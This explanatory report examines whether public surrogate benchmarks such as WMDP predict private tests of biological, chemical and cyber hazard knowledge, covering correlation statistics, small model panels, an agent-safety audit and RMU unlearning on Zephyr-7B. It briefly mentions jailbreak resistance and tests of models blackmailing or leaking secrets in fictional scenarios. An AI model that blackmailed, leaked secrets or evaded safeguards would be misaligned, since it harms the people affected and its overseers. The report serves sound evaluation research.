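# Do public surrogate benchmarks agree with private tests of hazardous AI capability?

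## What is a surrogate benchmark, and what is it supposed to stand for?

A surrogate benchmark is a published set of test questions for AI models that stands in for another set too dangerous to publish. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, test their models for knowledge that could help someone build a biological or chemical weapon or break into computer systems. The questions that best reveal this knowledge are risky to publish, so their writers keep them private. Outside researchers use milder questions and assume that a model's score on them indicates its score on the private ones. Checking that assumption requires access to both sets, which few people have.

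A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items, that researchers give to many models. The score is usually the share of items a model gets right, so 750 correct answers out of 1,000 make 75%. Blind guessing scores about 25% on a four-choice test. *New Report*, a February 2026 notice from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), separates two readings of such a score: how well a model does on these particular questions, and how well it would do on the larger population of similar questions. A surrogate benchmark needs a third reading, which is how well the model would do on the private questions. This reading is riskier because experts set those questions aside for being more dangerous than the rest.

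Dangerous capability tests are meant to show whether a model could give serious help to someone planning harm, and developers act on the results. For example, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections because it could no longer clearly rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make biological weapons, according to a review for the research group Epoch AI (Ho and Berg, 2025, *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*).

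### Why the dangerous questions stay private

Nick Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, used the term "information hazards" for risks that come from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, argued that the main security worry in biotechnology was shifting from materials to information, and that people should disclose information in the way that most disadvantages bad actors relative to good ones. Esvelt (2018), in *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards*, went further, arguing that even citing a hazard that is already public adds a little to the danger, and that a single well-meaning scientist can make a technical detail permanently public.

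Test questions about weapons-making are awkward to publish because a good question points to a step that matters and the answer key supplies it. Sometimes the way tasks are arranged is more hazardous than any single task. In *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models*, Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues (2025) broke down an attack with bacteria into nine categories, 27 elements and 117 tasks, as a basis for writing test questions. They published the categories, the elements and a few example tasks, but restricted the full ordered list of tasks to vetted users because it could give an attacker a step-by-step blueprint.

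Keeping test questions private can also reduce contamination, the risk that public questions enter a model's training data and the model may then score well from memory. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from a group of nine countries and the European Union, mentions this use. Contamination is separate from the information hazard, which is that publishing a question or task could help someone cause harm. Withheld items are those their owners keep private because of that hazard, and surrogate items are the released, non-hazardous ones meant to stand in for them.

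### What outsiders can learn about a secret test

Ho and Berg reviewed the published biorisk testing of eight AI companies in June 2025 and found that outsiders could learn very little from it. Automatically graded question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's, and readers could look up sample questions from the well-known public sets and judge them. The companies gave so little description of most other tests that Ho and Berg could do little more than take their word. Four of the eight, xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek, had released no information on whether they had run biorisk tests.

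One of Ho and Berg's examples is a trial in which Anthropic measured how much Claude Opus 4 helped people plan the acquisition of a bioweapon. Anthropic set its danger threshold at five times the score people achieved with the internet alone. That score was 25%, which puts the threshold at 125%, but the company's report did not state whether a score could exceed 100%. Stating the range of the scale would not help an attacker. Ho and Berg accept that information hazards explain some of what companies leave out, but think they are unlikely to explain all of it, because companies also have an incentive to test too little or to underreport what they find.

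Two related papers examined this complaint more systematically. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin and colleagues (2025) observed that no widely used standard existed for documenting dangerous capability tests, and wrote one. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) compared three of the most detailed company reports of spring 2025 with that standard. None of the reports gave an example question. The report on Claude Opus 4 included a private test of 33 "Bioweapons knowledge questions", but its description did not make clear whether the model had to recall facts or to reason and plan, and the same score would mean quite different things in the two cases.

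Openness lets others check a result, as another of their cases shows. OpenAI reported that its models o1 and o3 both scored 59% on an early version of the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of laboratory troubleshooting problems from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. In that version, a model had to pick one correct answer. SecureBio later ran both models in a harder format, where a model must find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. The earlier tie probably reflected a ceiling in the easier format, not a lack of progress. Nobody outside Anthropic and its contractors can make a similar check on the 33 bioweapons questions.

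Reed and colleagues suggest publishing one example as a remedy, with the sensitive parts blacked out if necessary. A surrogate benchmark applies the same remedy on a much larger scale, by publishing a full test of milder questions that anyone can run on any model.

### WMDP and its three levels of hazard

The best-known surrogate is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, or WMDP. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) released 3,668 four-choice questions: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. They objected that the private tests of the time were secret and covered only a few specific routes to harm, so a low score left the other routes unexamined. They meant WMDP to be open and broad, and also to serve as a target for research on unlearning, which means changing a trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge while keeping the rest.

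The WMDP paper divides knowledge into three levels, coloured green, yellow and red. Green is general knowledge that nobody would want to remove from a model, such as the fact that mitochondria power the cell or that ransomware is a type of malware. Red is the dangerous knowledge itself, such as a recipe for smallpox or the ability to attack a power grid. Yellow is the level between them, which includes expert-level virology and reverse engineering of software. WMDP's questions come from the yellow level and are supposed to stand for the red level.

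Li and colleagues chose yellow questions based on three kinds of connection to red knowledge, and each kind is a different reason to expect yellow and red scores to correlate.

- A precursor comes earlier on the same path. Published research on making known pathogens more transmissible precedes the development of novel viruses, so a model ignorant of the first probably lacks much of the second. A model that knows the first may still be unable to go on.
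- A neighbour lies close by in subject matter. Some topics in chemistry, such as how to obtain or synthesise a substance, contain questions of every degree of hazard, and the question-writers collected those near the boundary. Here the expectation rests on resemblance alone.
- A component is a part of the dangerous whole. A cyberweapon needs a payload, a trigger and a means of infection. Knowledge of all three parts still leaves the work of putting them together.

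The authors write that a model with a low score on their test probably lacks the knowledge needed for misuse. They concede that a model with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows into the sequence of steps needed for a weapon.

The team then filtered the questions, dropping any that specialists considered sensitive. In biology and chemistry, where most of the concern lay, two more specialists checked each question, and lawyers advised on compliance with US export controls. The team removed 122 biology questions during this process and kept them as a private set. It later reported that one model had similar accuracy on these and on the public questions. "Non-hazardous" is a judgement of degree. The team chose areas whose disclosure was unlikely to add significant risk, and much of the material could already be found with a routine online search.

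This filter makes the public questions safe by removing those closest to the hazardous knowledge the benchmark is supposed to stand for. The public questions therefore differ from the withheld ones by design, and the size of the difference depends partly on how well the reviewers did their job. Questions closer to the hazardous knowledge would better predict whether a model has it, but they would also be more dangerous to publish.

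Critics doubt that the yellow questions were close enough. Ho and Berg think many of them read like a science quiz, perhaps because the benchmark's designers had unlearning in mind more than practical laboratory work. Ackerman and colleagues object to adding up separate questions at all. A model might fail 75% of a benchmark's questions on practical know-how, yet the 25% it answers correctly might together give fairly complete instructions for one task. The model would then be dangerous despite its reassuringly low score. If they are right, a single percentage on a withheld test could mislead in the same way too.

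### Predicting a score and sharing a skill

The word "proxy" can cover two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that the surrogate score predicts the withheld score, and the second is that it does so because both tests draw on the same dangerous skill. *The WMDP Benchmark*, an announcement of the benchmark by the Center for AI Safety, describes its contents as information that correlates with hazardous knowledge, neighbours it or is a component of it. Information can correlate statistically with hazardous knowledge without being part of its content, and the reverse is also possible.

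Two tests may agree closely across a mixed group of AI models even if they cover different subjects, because a newer and larger model tends to beat an older and smaller one at nearly everything. Similarly, in a primary school with pupils aged six to eleven, spelling scores will predict arithmetic scores rather well because older children are better at both, even though the two are different skills. Within a single class of nine-year-olds, the prediction would be much weaker.

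Which claim matters depends on how the surrogate is used. The first is enough for a rough forecast of how an ordinary new model would do on the private test. The second is needed once a developer has altered the model, for example by making it unlearn virology, because its general ability then no longer indicates what it knows about viruses. *Validity*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement from Stanford AIMS Lab, treats validity as a property of how people interpret a score, not of the test by itself. On that view, evidence that a surrogate is useful for forecasting does not establish that the two tests measure a shared skill.

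To keep the possible explanations apart it helps to distinguish three sorts of ability, for which locks make a harmless illustration.

General capability is what helps a model on almost any test, such as the ability to follow a long written puzzle about who holds which key. Researchers often summarise it in one number computed from many unrelated benchmarks. Domain skill is ability in a whole field beyond what general capability predicts. A model has domain skill in locks if it can explain how a key lifts the pins inside a cylinder to the right height, and does better on such questions than its performance elsewhere would suggest. Hazard-specific skill is ability on the dangerous part of the field beyond what the other two predict, such as opening a particular bank safe without the combination, which a locksmith who knows everything about cylinders may be unable to do.

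Some scores in Li and colleagues illustrate the first two. They tested several 2023 models on MMLU, a public exam covering dozens of academic subjects. Mixtral-8x7B beat the smaller Zephyr-7B by 68% to 58% overall and by 83% to 68% in college biology, but came slightly behind in virology, at 50% against 52%. So a subject score need not follow the overall score. On WMDP's biology questions, Mixtral led again, by 75% to 64%, close to its overall lead on MMLU. Two models and a two-point gap establish nothing, but the pattern raises the concern that a surrogate written to measure a special field may instead rank models by their overall strength.

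A surrogate that measures only domain skill may still be relevant to the risk, though it would be a poor guide to performance on the withheld items. *FUSE* (2026), a testing framework that includes a bank of 3,773 biology and chemistry questions, classes only 304 of them as hazard-specific. The rest cover mostly prerequisite science, which the paper describes as what a non-expert attacker lacks. A model that teaches ordinary microbiology well may therefore already help such a person.

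Three kinds of evidence can show how far surrogate and withheld items agree. The first is the correlation between total scores across a model panel (a set of models all run on both tests), which shows whether models that do well on one test also do well on the other. The second is item-level agreement, which compares models' right and wrong answers on individual surrogate items with their answers on comparable withheld items. The third is a held-out comparison, which checks the public score against items or models that were not used to build the public test.

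Each of these requires someone with access to the withheld items to run them, preferably on many models from different developers. This was unusual in mid-2025. Ho and Berg found it rare to know how one company's model performed on another company's test, except on saturated public benchmarks, where most strong models already scored near the maximum.

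## How is agreement between two tests measured?

Researchers who run the same models on a surrogate test and a withheld one usually summarize the agreement with a correlation coefficient. It is 1 when the two sets of scores rise together perfectly, 0 when they show no tendency to rise or fall together, and −1 when the best models on one test are the worst on the other. Papers use three coefficients, Pearson's, Spearman's and Kendall's, which can give different values for the same scores. None of them shows whether the withheld scores are high or low.

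The following panel of eight models is invented, with round numbers to keep the arithmetic short.

| Model | Surrogate score (%) | Withheld score (%) | Surrogate rank | Withheld rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 85 | 66 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 75 | 50 | 2 | 3 |
| C | 70 | 58 | 3 | 2 |
| D | 65 | 44 | 4 | 4 |
| E | 55 | 36 | 5 | 6 |
| F | 50 | 40 | 6 | 5 |
| G | 45 | 28 | 7 | 8 |
| H | 35 | 30 | 8 | 7 |

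### Pearson, Spearman and Kendall

Pearson's r compares how far each model is from the panel's average on the two tests:

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √( Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)² )

Here x is a model's surrogate score, y is its withheld score, x̄ and ȳ are the panel averages, and Σ means the sum over all the models. Model A is 25 points above the surrogate average of 60 and 22 points above the withheld average of 44, so it adds 25 × 22 = 550 to the top of the fraction. Model H is 25 points below the surrogate average and 14 below the withheld average, so it adds (−25) × (−14) = 350. The total for all eight models is 1,450. The squared distances from the average add up to 1,950 for the surrogate and 1,248 for the withheld test, and the square root of their product is 1,560. So r = 1,450 / 1,560 = 0.93.

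Pearson's r stays the same if every withheld score rises by 20 points, or if all the gaps between models shrink by half. It measures how closely the scores follow a straight line, so a strong but curved relationship gives a value below 1. It also depends heavily on models with extreme scores, such as Model A, which alone supplies more than a third of the 1,450.

Spearman's ρ (the Greek letter rho) is Pearson's r computed on the ranks. When no models tie, there is a shortcut:

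ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models. Six of the eight models are one place out, so Σd² = 6 and ρ = 1 − 36/504 = 0.93. The size of the gaps no longer matters. Models B and C change places over a gap of eight points on the withheld test, and G and H over a gap of two, but both swaps lower ρ by the same amount.

Kendall's τ (tau) counts pairs of models. With C pairs in the same order on both tests and D pairs in opposite orders,

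τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2)

Eight models make 28 pairs. Here 25 are in the same order and three are reversed, so τ = 22/28 = 0.79. This is lower than the other two coefficients for the same scores, so comparing one paper's τ with another paper's ρ makes no sense. τ converts directly into the share of pairs in the same order, which here is 89%. It also falls less than ρ when a single model drops a long way. If model A came last on the withheld test and the other seven kept their surrogate order, ρ would drop to 0.33 but τ only to 0.50.

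### Perfect agreement at very different levels

Suppose the owners of the withheld items had written a different test. The next table shows how the same models might score on three alternatives. The models rank in the same order on all three as on the surrogate.

| Model | Surrogate (%) | Hard test (%) | Easy test (%) | Test with a jump (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 85 | 35 | 97 | 84 |
| B | 75 | 33 | 95 | 31 |
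| C | 70 | 32 | 94 | 30 |
| D | 65 | 31 | 93 | 29 |
| E | 55 | 29 | 91 | 28 |
| F | 50 | 28 | 90 | 27 |
| G | 45 | 27 | 89 | 26 |
| H | 35 | 25 | 87 | 25 |
| Pearson's r with surrogate | | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| Spearman's ρ with surrogate | | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Kendall's τ with surrogate | | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

On the hard test the best model gets 35%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. On the easy test the worst model gets 87%. All three coefficients are exactly 1 in both cases. If a developer added safeguards to any model scoring above 60%, no model would need them on the hard test and every model would need them on the easy one. An outsider who saw only a published correlation of 1 couldn't tell which was true.

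Someone with both sets of scores could work out how to convert surrogate scores to withheld ones. For the hard test, the conversion is to divide the surrogate score by five and add 18. An outsider has only the surrogate score and the coefficient, which don't show how far off a predicted withheld score is likely to be. The size of that error matters most near a danger threshold.

On the last test, seven models score close to chance while model A gets 84%. Both rank coefficients stay at 1 because A was already in first place. Pearson's r falls to 0.68 because no straight line fits the scores well. Dangerous capability tests are meant to catch a sudden jump by the strongest model, so reporting only rank correlations could hide the most important result in a paper's data. A plot of the two sets of scores would show the jump.

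### Noise lowers a correlation

In the original panel, models G and H changed places over a gap of two points. On a test of 122 questions that is two or three questions, and a different draw of questions could easily have put them the other way round. Some of the disagreement between two tests is always of this kind. Reliability is the share of the variation in a test's scores that reflects real differences between models and not noise:

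reliability = variance of true scores / (variance of true scores + variance of noise)

A true score is the average a model would get if it repeated the test endlessly with new questions of the same kind. Nobody can observe it, but researchers can estimate a test's reliability by splitting the questions at random into two halves, scoring every model on each half and correlating the two sets of scores. Half a test is noisier than a whole one, so they adjust the correlation, r, upwards with the Spearman–Brown formula, 2r / (1 + r). A correlation of 0.67 between the halves gives an estimated reliability of 0.80 for the full test.

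If the noise in one test has nothing to do with the noise in the other, it cancels out on average in the top of Pearson's formula. It does not cancel in the bottom, because noise makes the scores on each test more spread out. The correlation therefore comes out too small. Spearman published the relationship in 1904:

observed r = true r × √(reliability of one test × reliability of the other)

Suppose a surrogate has a reliability of 0.95 and a withheld test has a reliability of 0.80. Even if the two tests measured exactly the same ability, their scores would correlate at only 0.87, the square root of 0.95 × 0.80. An observed correlation of 0.80 should therefore be compared with 0.87 rather than 1, and it corresponds to a true correlation of 0.80 / 0.87, or about 0.92.

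The correction for attenuation undoes this shrinkage by dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. It works well when both reliabilities are high and well estimated. Otherwise the corrected value can be far from the true correlation, or even exceed 1, the maximum possible. *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize correlations*, a psychology paper, describes a simulation with a true correlation of 0.80 in which the corrected values ranged from 0.38 to 1.72. Li and Ni (2026) found the same problem in machine learning in *Measured or Real?*. Within each of 100 image classes, they correlated two measures of how hard a training image is for a classifier, and the textbook correction gave impossible values in 70 of the classes.

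Li and Ni propose correcting a correlation only when both reliabilities pass a significance test, and then dividing by the upper end of each reliability's confidence range, which keeps the correction modest. In simulations with a reliability of only 0.2, their rule more than halved the error of the uncorrected correlation when 500 things were measured, but left the correlation uncorrected in 94% of runs when 20 were measured. Panels of models that have taken both a public and a secret test are likely to have closer to 20 models than 500, so a corrected correlation from such a panel is of little use unless the uncorrected one and both reliabilities are reported with it.

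Noise can also raise a correlation if the errors in the two tests are related, which Spearman's formula assumes they are not. In one of Li and Ni's simulations, errors that correlated at 0.3 added 0.15 to the estimate. Two tests may also correlate partly because they are scored the same way. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 public benchmarks. Among the benchmarks on reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared scoring format was a stronger predictor of high correlation than a shared subject (regression coefficients of 0.28 and 0.14). The effect was strongest when another language model graded free-text answers. A surrogate and a withheld test with the same automatic grader might therefore agree partly because of the grader.

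Splitting the questions into halves also captures only the noise from the choice of questions, not the noise from the wording and layout of the prompt. Li and Ni compared two small open models, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2-1.5B, on a public set of school science questions. Llama led by 3.8 points when the prompt contained only the question, and Qwen led by 16.6 points when two solved examples came first. If a developer ran the public test one way and the private test the other, these two models would swap ranks for reasons unrelated to hazardous knowledge.

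### Panels of similar models

A test's reliability depends on how much the models in the panel differ. The sampling error of a percentage score is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the model's true accuracy and n is the number of questions. For example, a model with a true accuracy of 65% on WMDP's 122 private biology questions has a sampling error of √(0.65 × 0.35 / 122) = 0.043, or about 4.3 percentage points.

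In a panel that runs from small, old models to large, new ones, the true scores might have a standard deviation of 15 points, which gives a reliability of 15² / (15² + 4.3²) = 0.92. In a panel of leading models released within a few months of each other, the standard deviation might be only 5 points. The reliability would then be 5² / (5² + 4.3²) = 0.57, even though the questions and the noise are the same.

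WMDP's 1,273 public biology questions have a sampling error of only about 1.3 points, so nearly all the noise comes from the short private test. If the true correlation were 0.92 in both panels, and the public scores had the same spread as the private ones, the observed correlation would be about 0.88 in the wide panel and 0.67 in the narrow one. The correlation would be lower in the narrow panel only because its models are closer in strength, an effect called range restriction. The drop would not mean that the surrogate had stopped working for leading models.

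Even without noise, the correlation is lower in a narrow panel, because two tests rarely measure exactly the same thing and the part they do not share makes up more of the variation. Suppose again that true scores on both tests have a standard deviation of 15 points and correlate at 0.92. A model's true withheld score then typically differs by about 6 points from the one predicted from its surrogate score. Among models whose surrogate scores have a standard deviation of 5 points, the typical difference is still about 6 points, but the surrogate scores vary much less, so the true correlation falls to 0.62.

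On real leaderboards, the correlation between two tests can also fall when only a narrower group of models is compared, sometimes slightly and sometimes sharply. *BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) analysed 4,576 models on a public leaderboard. Two of its tests, the reasoning test BBH and the knowledge test MMLU-Pro, had a Spearman correlation of 0.96 across all models and 0.88 among models with at least 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, a common measure of its size). This drop is small, and the two tests remain nearly interchangeable.

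The results for another pair of tests were quite different. MATH (competition problems) and MuSR (reasoning about long stories) correlated at about +0.5 across the whole leaderboard, but at −0.64 in a selection of 188 mostly well-known models. Sha and Zhao think this reversal comes largely from the different mix of model sizes in the two groups, since larger models tend to be better at both tests. But the correlation within the 188 stayed negative when they adjusted for size, so the selection must have differed in other ways too, perhaps in how developers had trained the models.

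A correlation therefore depends on the panel of models tested as well as on the two tests. The easiest way to get a high correlation is to use a wide panel of old and new models, but the decisions that matter for hazardous capabilities concern a handful of the strongest models, which all have similar scores.

When a test is saturated, the remaining differences between strong models are mostly noise, so its correlation with another test is almost guaranteed to be low. Desai and colleagues dropped four benchmarks from their analysis because the best model scored barely higher than the middle-ranked one.

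### How much a small panel can show

Even with reliable tests and a wide range of models, a correlation from eight models is only a rough estimate. The usual way to express the uncertainty is a 95% confidence interval, and the statistician Ronald Fisher devised the standard method for Pearson's r. It first converts r into a quantity whose random errors are close to a bell curve:

z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

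The standard error of z is 1/√(n − 3), where n is the number of models. The 95% interval for z extends 1.96 standard errors either side of it, and converting both ends back into correlations gives the interval for r. For the invented panel of eight models, r = 0.93 gives z = 1.65, with a standard error of 0.45. The interval is 0.78 to 2.53 for z and 0.65 to 0.99 for r. A surrogate with a correlation of 0.65 would often put models in the wrong order, while one with 0.99 would almost never do so, and eight models are too few to show which kind of surrogate this is. With 30 models and the same r, the interval would be 0.86 to 0.97.

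Rank correlations need a slightly wider interval. *An introduction to new robust linear and monotonic correlation coefficients* gives a version of Fisher's method that uses (1 + r²/2) / (n − 3) as the variance of z. For the panel's Spearman correlation of 0.93, the resulting interval is 0.54 to 0.99.

The bootstrap is an alternative that needs no formula. A computer draws eight models at random from the eight in the panel, allowing repeats, and calculates the correlation. It does this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. The method is flexible, but each draw contains only about five different models on average, and none can contain a model that the researchers did not test. The method fails when agreement is perfect. If all eight models are in the same order on both tests, every draw gives a Spearman correlation of 1 and the interval runs from 1 to 1, which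 wrongly implies that there is no uncertainty.

### The agent-safety audit

A recent audit shows that comparing benchmarks on a small panel of models can be badly misleading. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, asked whether one safety benchmark for AI agents (models that carry out tasks with tools such as email) can stand in for another. They ran four such benchmarks on up to 22 models from nine developers. None of the four contains withheld weapons questions, so the results are not evidence about WMDP or its private counterparts. But the problem of substitution is the same, and the audit reports how its results changed as the panel grew.

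In the R-Judge benchmark, a model reads records of what an agent did and judges whether each is unsafe. Specificity is the share of harmless records that the model correctly labels harmless. Its rank correlation with MMLU, the public exam of academic subjects, was 0.85 on the first nine models but 0.16 on 20 models. The first result looked like strong evidence that the safety score mostly measured general knowledge, but the result on 20 models did not support this.

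A second correlation similarly disappeared with a larger set of models. Across seven models, R-Judge specificity had a correlation of −0.64 with safety on AgentHarm, a test of whether agents carry out harmful tasks, suggesting a trade-off between two kinds of safety. Across 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. Wang and colleagues then drew random sets of seven from the 18 and found that a quarter of them gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. Someone who tested only seven of these models would therefore have had about a one in four chance of finding a substantial correlation that is absent from the larger set.

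The lower correlations are more likely to come from the change in the set of models than from noisy tests. R-Judge specificity, AgentHarm and MMLU each had a split-half reliability of 0.96 or higher, so the choice of questions could have lowered the correlations by only a few hundredths.

A confidence interval would have helped with one of the two results. For the correlation of −0.64 across seven models, the rank version of Fisher's method gives an interval of roughly −0.95 to 0.31, which includes zero, so a careful reader would have suspended judgement. For the correlation of 0.85 across nine models, it gives 0.31 to 0.98, which does not include the later figure of 0.16. Either the interval was too narrow or the first nine models were unrepresentative by chance. Fisher's method assumes that the models are drawn independently and at random from a larger population, but researchers test the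 models they have access to, often several from the same developer.

The audit also found that scoring the same answers differently changed the correlation. Across the same 20 models, R-Judge's balanced accuracy, which weights harmless and unsafe records equally, correlated with MMLU at 0.71, while its specificity correlated at only 0.16. A claim that two tests agree should therefore name the exact score used on each, and ideally researchers would choose both scores before seeing the results.

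### Why related models count for less

Models from one developer often share training data, methods and even a base model. Suppose a company trains five models on the same virology papers, and all five do better on the withheld questions than their surrogate scores predict. On a plot they look like five separate observations, but the shared papers may explain all five results.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how similar models are by comparing their mistakes. On one leaderboard of four-choice questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same developer agreed more often, and on a second leaderboard so did models with the same basic design or of similar size. Accurate models made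 especially similar mistakes, even when they were from different companies. This is a problem here because the most accurate models are also the ones whose hazardous knowledge matters most.

Statisticians sometimes express the loss of information as an effective sample size. If n models fall into families of m, and results within a family correlate at c, the panel provides roughly as much information as n / (1 + (m − 1)c) independent models. Eight models in two families of four, with c = 0.5, are equivalent to 8/2.5, or about three. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) uses the same idea to estimate that five models judging software were equivalent to about 1.6 independent ones. *Hidden Clones* (2026) uses a different calculation to estimate that 17 models that answer questions about images are equivalent to fewer than three. Both figures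 concern shared errors on individual questions, so they do not apply exactly to a correlation between total scores, but they suggest that a panel can provide much less evidence than the same number of independent models would.

One remedy is to resample whole families or developers in the bootstrap, so that related models are included or left out together. Desai and colleagues did this with 53 models from 31 families. Wang and colleagues did it for their strongest result. After adjusting for general knowledge, they found a correlation of 0.72 across 19 models between AgentHarm and a separate test of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards). Resampling whole developers gave an interval of 0.17 to 0.97, which is wider than the interval of about 0.33 to 0.90 that Fisher's method for ranks would give, because that method treats the 19 models as independent.

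A stricter remedy is to average the models in each family and correlate the averages. *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* (2026) does this for two measures from a study of debates among AI models. The averages for seven families had a Spearman correlation of 0.89, which stayed at or above 0.83 when any one family was left out. Seven points are very few, but the result does not depend on one company's models. A surrogate that passed this check would be more convincing than one with a higher correlation across 20 models from three companies.

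At the other extreme, all the models in the panel come from one family. In *Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models from Natural Language Processing Benchmarks*, Schaeffer, Koura and colleagues (2025) compared 160 benchmark scores with 55 human ratings for four versions of Meta's Llama 2, with 7, 13, 34 and 70 billion parameters. They found mostly strong correlations. However, any score that rises steadily with model size will rank these four in the same order, whatever it measures. Even unrelated rankings of four models match perfectly one time in 24, so 8,800 pairs of measures would produce hundreds of perfect matches by chance. Schaeffer and colleagues warn that their predictions may not generalise from so small a sample.

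There is also little reason to expect one model family's pattern to hold for another. In a larger panel, Wang and colleagues compared general knowledge with how reliably models avoided blackmail and leaking secrets in fictional scenarios. The correlation was +0.59 among eight OpenAI models, so the more knowledgeable models tended to behave better. Among four Mistral models it was −1.00, meaning that the more knowledgeable models behaved worse.

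## What happened when released and withheld questions were compared directly?

Li and colleagues tested one model, Zephyr-7B, on WMDP's public biology questions and on the 122 biology questions they had removed as too sensitive to publish. The model's accuracy was similar on the two sets, both before and after they made it unlearn biosecurity knowledge. They concluded that WMDP is a reasonable proxy for especially hazardous knowledge. This direct comparison supports the benchmark, but it covers only two versions of a single small model, and the results after unlearning have more than one possible explanation.

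### The 122 private questions

The 122 private questions began as candidates for the public benchmark, so they probably cover similar topics, and differences in format or style can't explain a gap between the two scores. Their shared origin also makes agreement more likely. The writers were trying to produce questions that would be safe to publish, and these 122 turned out to be too hazardous. They probably lie close to the boundary between WMDP's yellow and red levels. A company testing for dangerous knowledge has no reason to stay near that boundary, and its private test may ask for long written answers or plans. Similar scores on the public questions and these 122 don't show how well WMDP would predict the results of such a test.

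The scoring method also removed refusals as a possible source of error. Li and colleagues showed the model each question with its four options and recorded whichever letter, A, B, C or D, the model assigned the highest probability. This method always produces an answer, even to a question that a chatbot would refuse to discuss. If Zephyr-7B had been able to refuse, it might have refused more of the sensitive questions, which would have lowered its private score for reasons unrelated to knowledge.

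When Li and colleagues announced the benchmark, it had 4,157 questions and they called their unlearning method CUT. The version they published at a machine-learning conference in July 2024 has 3,668 questions and a simpler method called RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning). The test on Zephyr-7B described above used RMU.

The announcement and the paper also state the result with different degrees of confidence. The announcement says that unlearning the public information removes the model's knowledge on both sets of questions. In describing how WMDP was designed, the paper cites the private test as showing that models with lower WMDP scores are less capable of malicious use. The test can't support that last claim, because Zephyr-7B answered multiple-choice questions and nobody measured how much it could help with an attack.

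### How far apart the two scores could be

Zephyr-7B scored 63.7% on the public biology questions before unlearning and 31.2% afterwards. Li and colleagues present the private scores in a chart and describe them as similar, without a statistical test. With only 122 questions, the model's true accuracy on the two sets could still differ considerably.

The sampling error calculated earlier is a little over 4 points on the private questions and about 1.3 on the public ones, so the 95% margin for the gap between the two scores is about ±9 points, both before and after unlearning. Even if the scores had matched exactly, the model's true accuracy on sensitive questions of this kind could have been 9 points higher or lower than on the public ones.

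Yi-34B, a 34-billion-parameter model from 01.AI, beat the 7-billion-parameter Zephyr-7B by 11.6 points on the public biology questions. The private test could have missed a gap nearly that large. Halving its margin of error would take about four times as many private questions.

Another way to judge the private score is to compare it with scores on random draws from the public set. Zephyr-7B would score between about 56% and 72% on 95% of random draws of 122 public questions. The private score would probably fall in that range if the sensitive questions were no different from the rest, but it often would too if they were somewhat harder or easier.

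The public and private scores matched at about 64% before unlearning and at 31% after it. The first match is better evidence that the two sets of questions test the same knowledge, because the model still had knowledge to show. The second match shows that unlearning lowered the private score too, but it is weak evidence that the questions test the same knowledge. A model that can no longer make sense of a subject will score near the guessing level of 25% on every set of questions about it, so once unlearning had affected the private score at all, the two scores were bound to be close.

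A match in level is useful, though, because two sets of scores can correlate perfectly even when one is far above the other, as in the earlier example of the invented hard and easy tests. Zephyr-7B's results suggest that a public score can be read as a rough estimate of a private one without conversion, at least for this model and these 122 questions.

The comparison has only two data points, too few for a useful correlation, because any two points that rise together have a correlation of exactly 1. Li and colleagues nonetheless write that unlearning on the public set correlates with unlearning the more hazardous knowledge. Their paper gives public scores for ten models or model versions: five of Zephyr-7B, two each of Yi-34B and Mixtral-8x7B, and GPT-4. Running all ten on the private questions would have made a small panel. Testing GPT-4 would have meant sending sensitive questions to OpenAI,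 but anyone can download the other three models and run them privately.

### How the unlearning worked

The unlearning step is both a safety measure and an experiment. It changes what one model knows about one subject and leaves most of its other abilities in place, which a comparison of strong and weak models doesn't do. If the model's private score falls along with its public score, general capability is a poor explanation for the agreement between the two tests.

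RMU changes a model's hidden states, which are the lists of numbers it computes for each piece of text as it passes through the network's layers. Training minimises the sum of two terms:

loss = average of ‖h_new − c·u‖² on hazardous text + α × average of ‖h_new − h_old‖² on ordinary text

Here h_new and h_old are the hidden states in the altered and original models, u is a fixed random direction, c sets how far to push, and α sets the weight of the second term. The first term pushes the hidden states for hazardous text towards a large, meaningless value. The second keeps the hidden states for ordinary text where they were. In Zephyr-7B, Li and colleagues applied both terms at the seventh layer and changed the weights only in that layer and the two before it. Their experiments suggested that later layers then have difficulty processing the inflated values.

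The hazardous text for biology was scientific papers, including those the team had used to write WMDP's biology questions. The ordinary text came from Wikipedia. The training did not use the WMDP questions, so forgetting particular questions cannot explain the drop in the public score.

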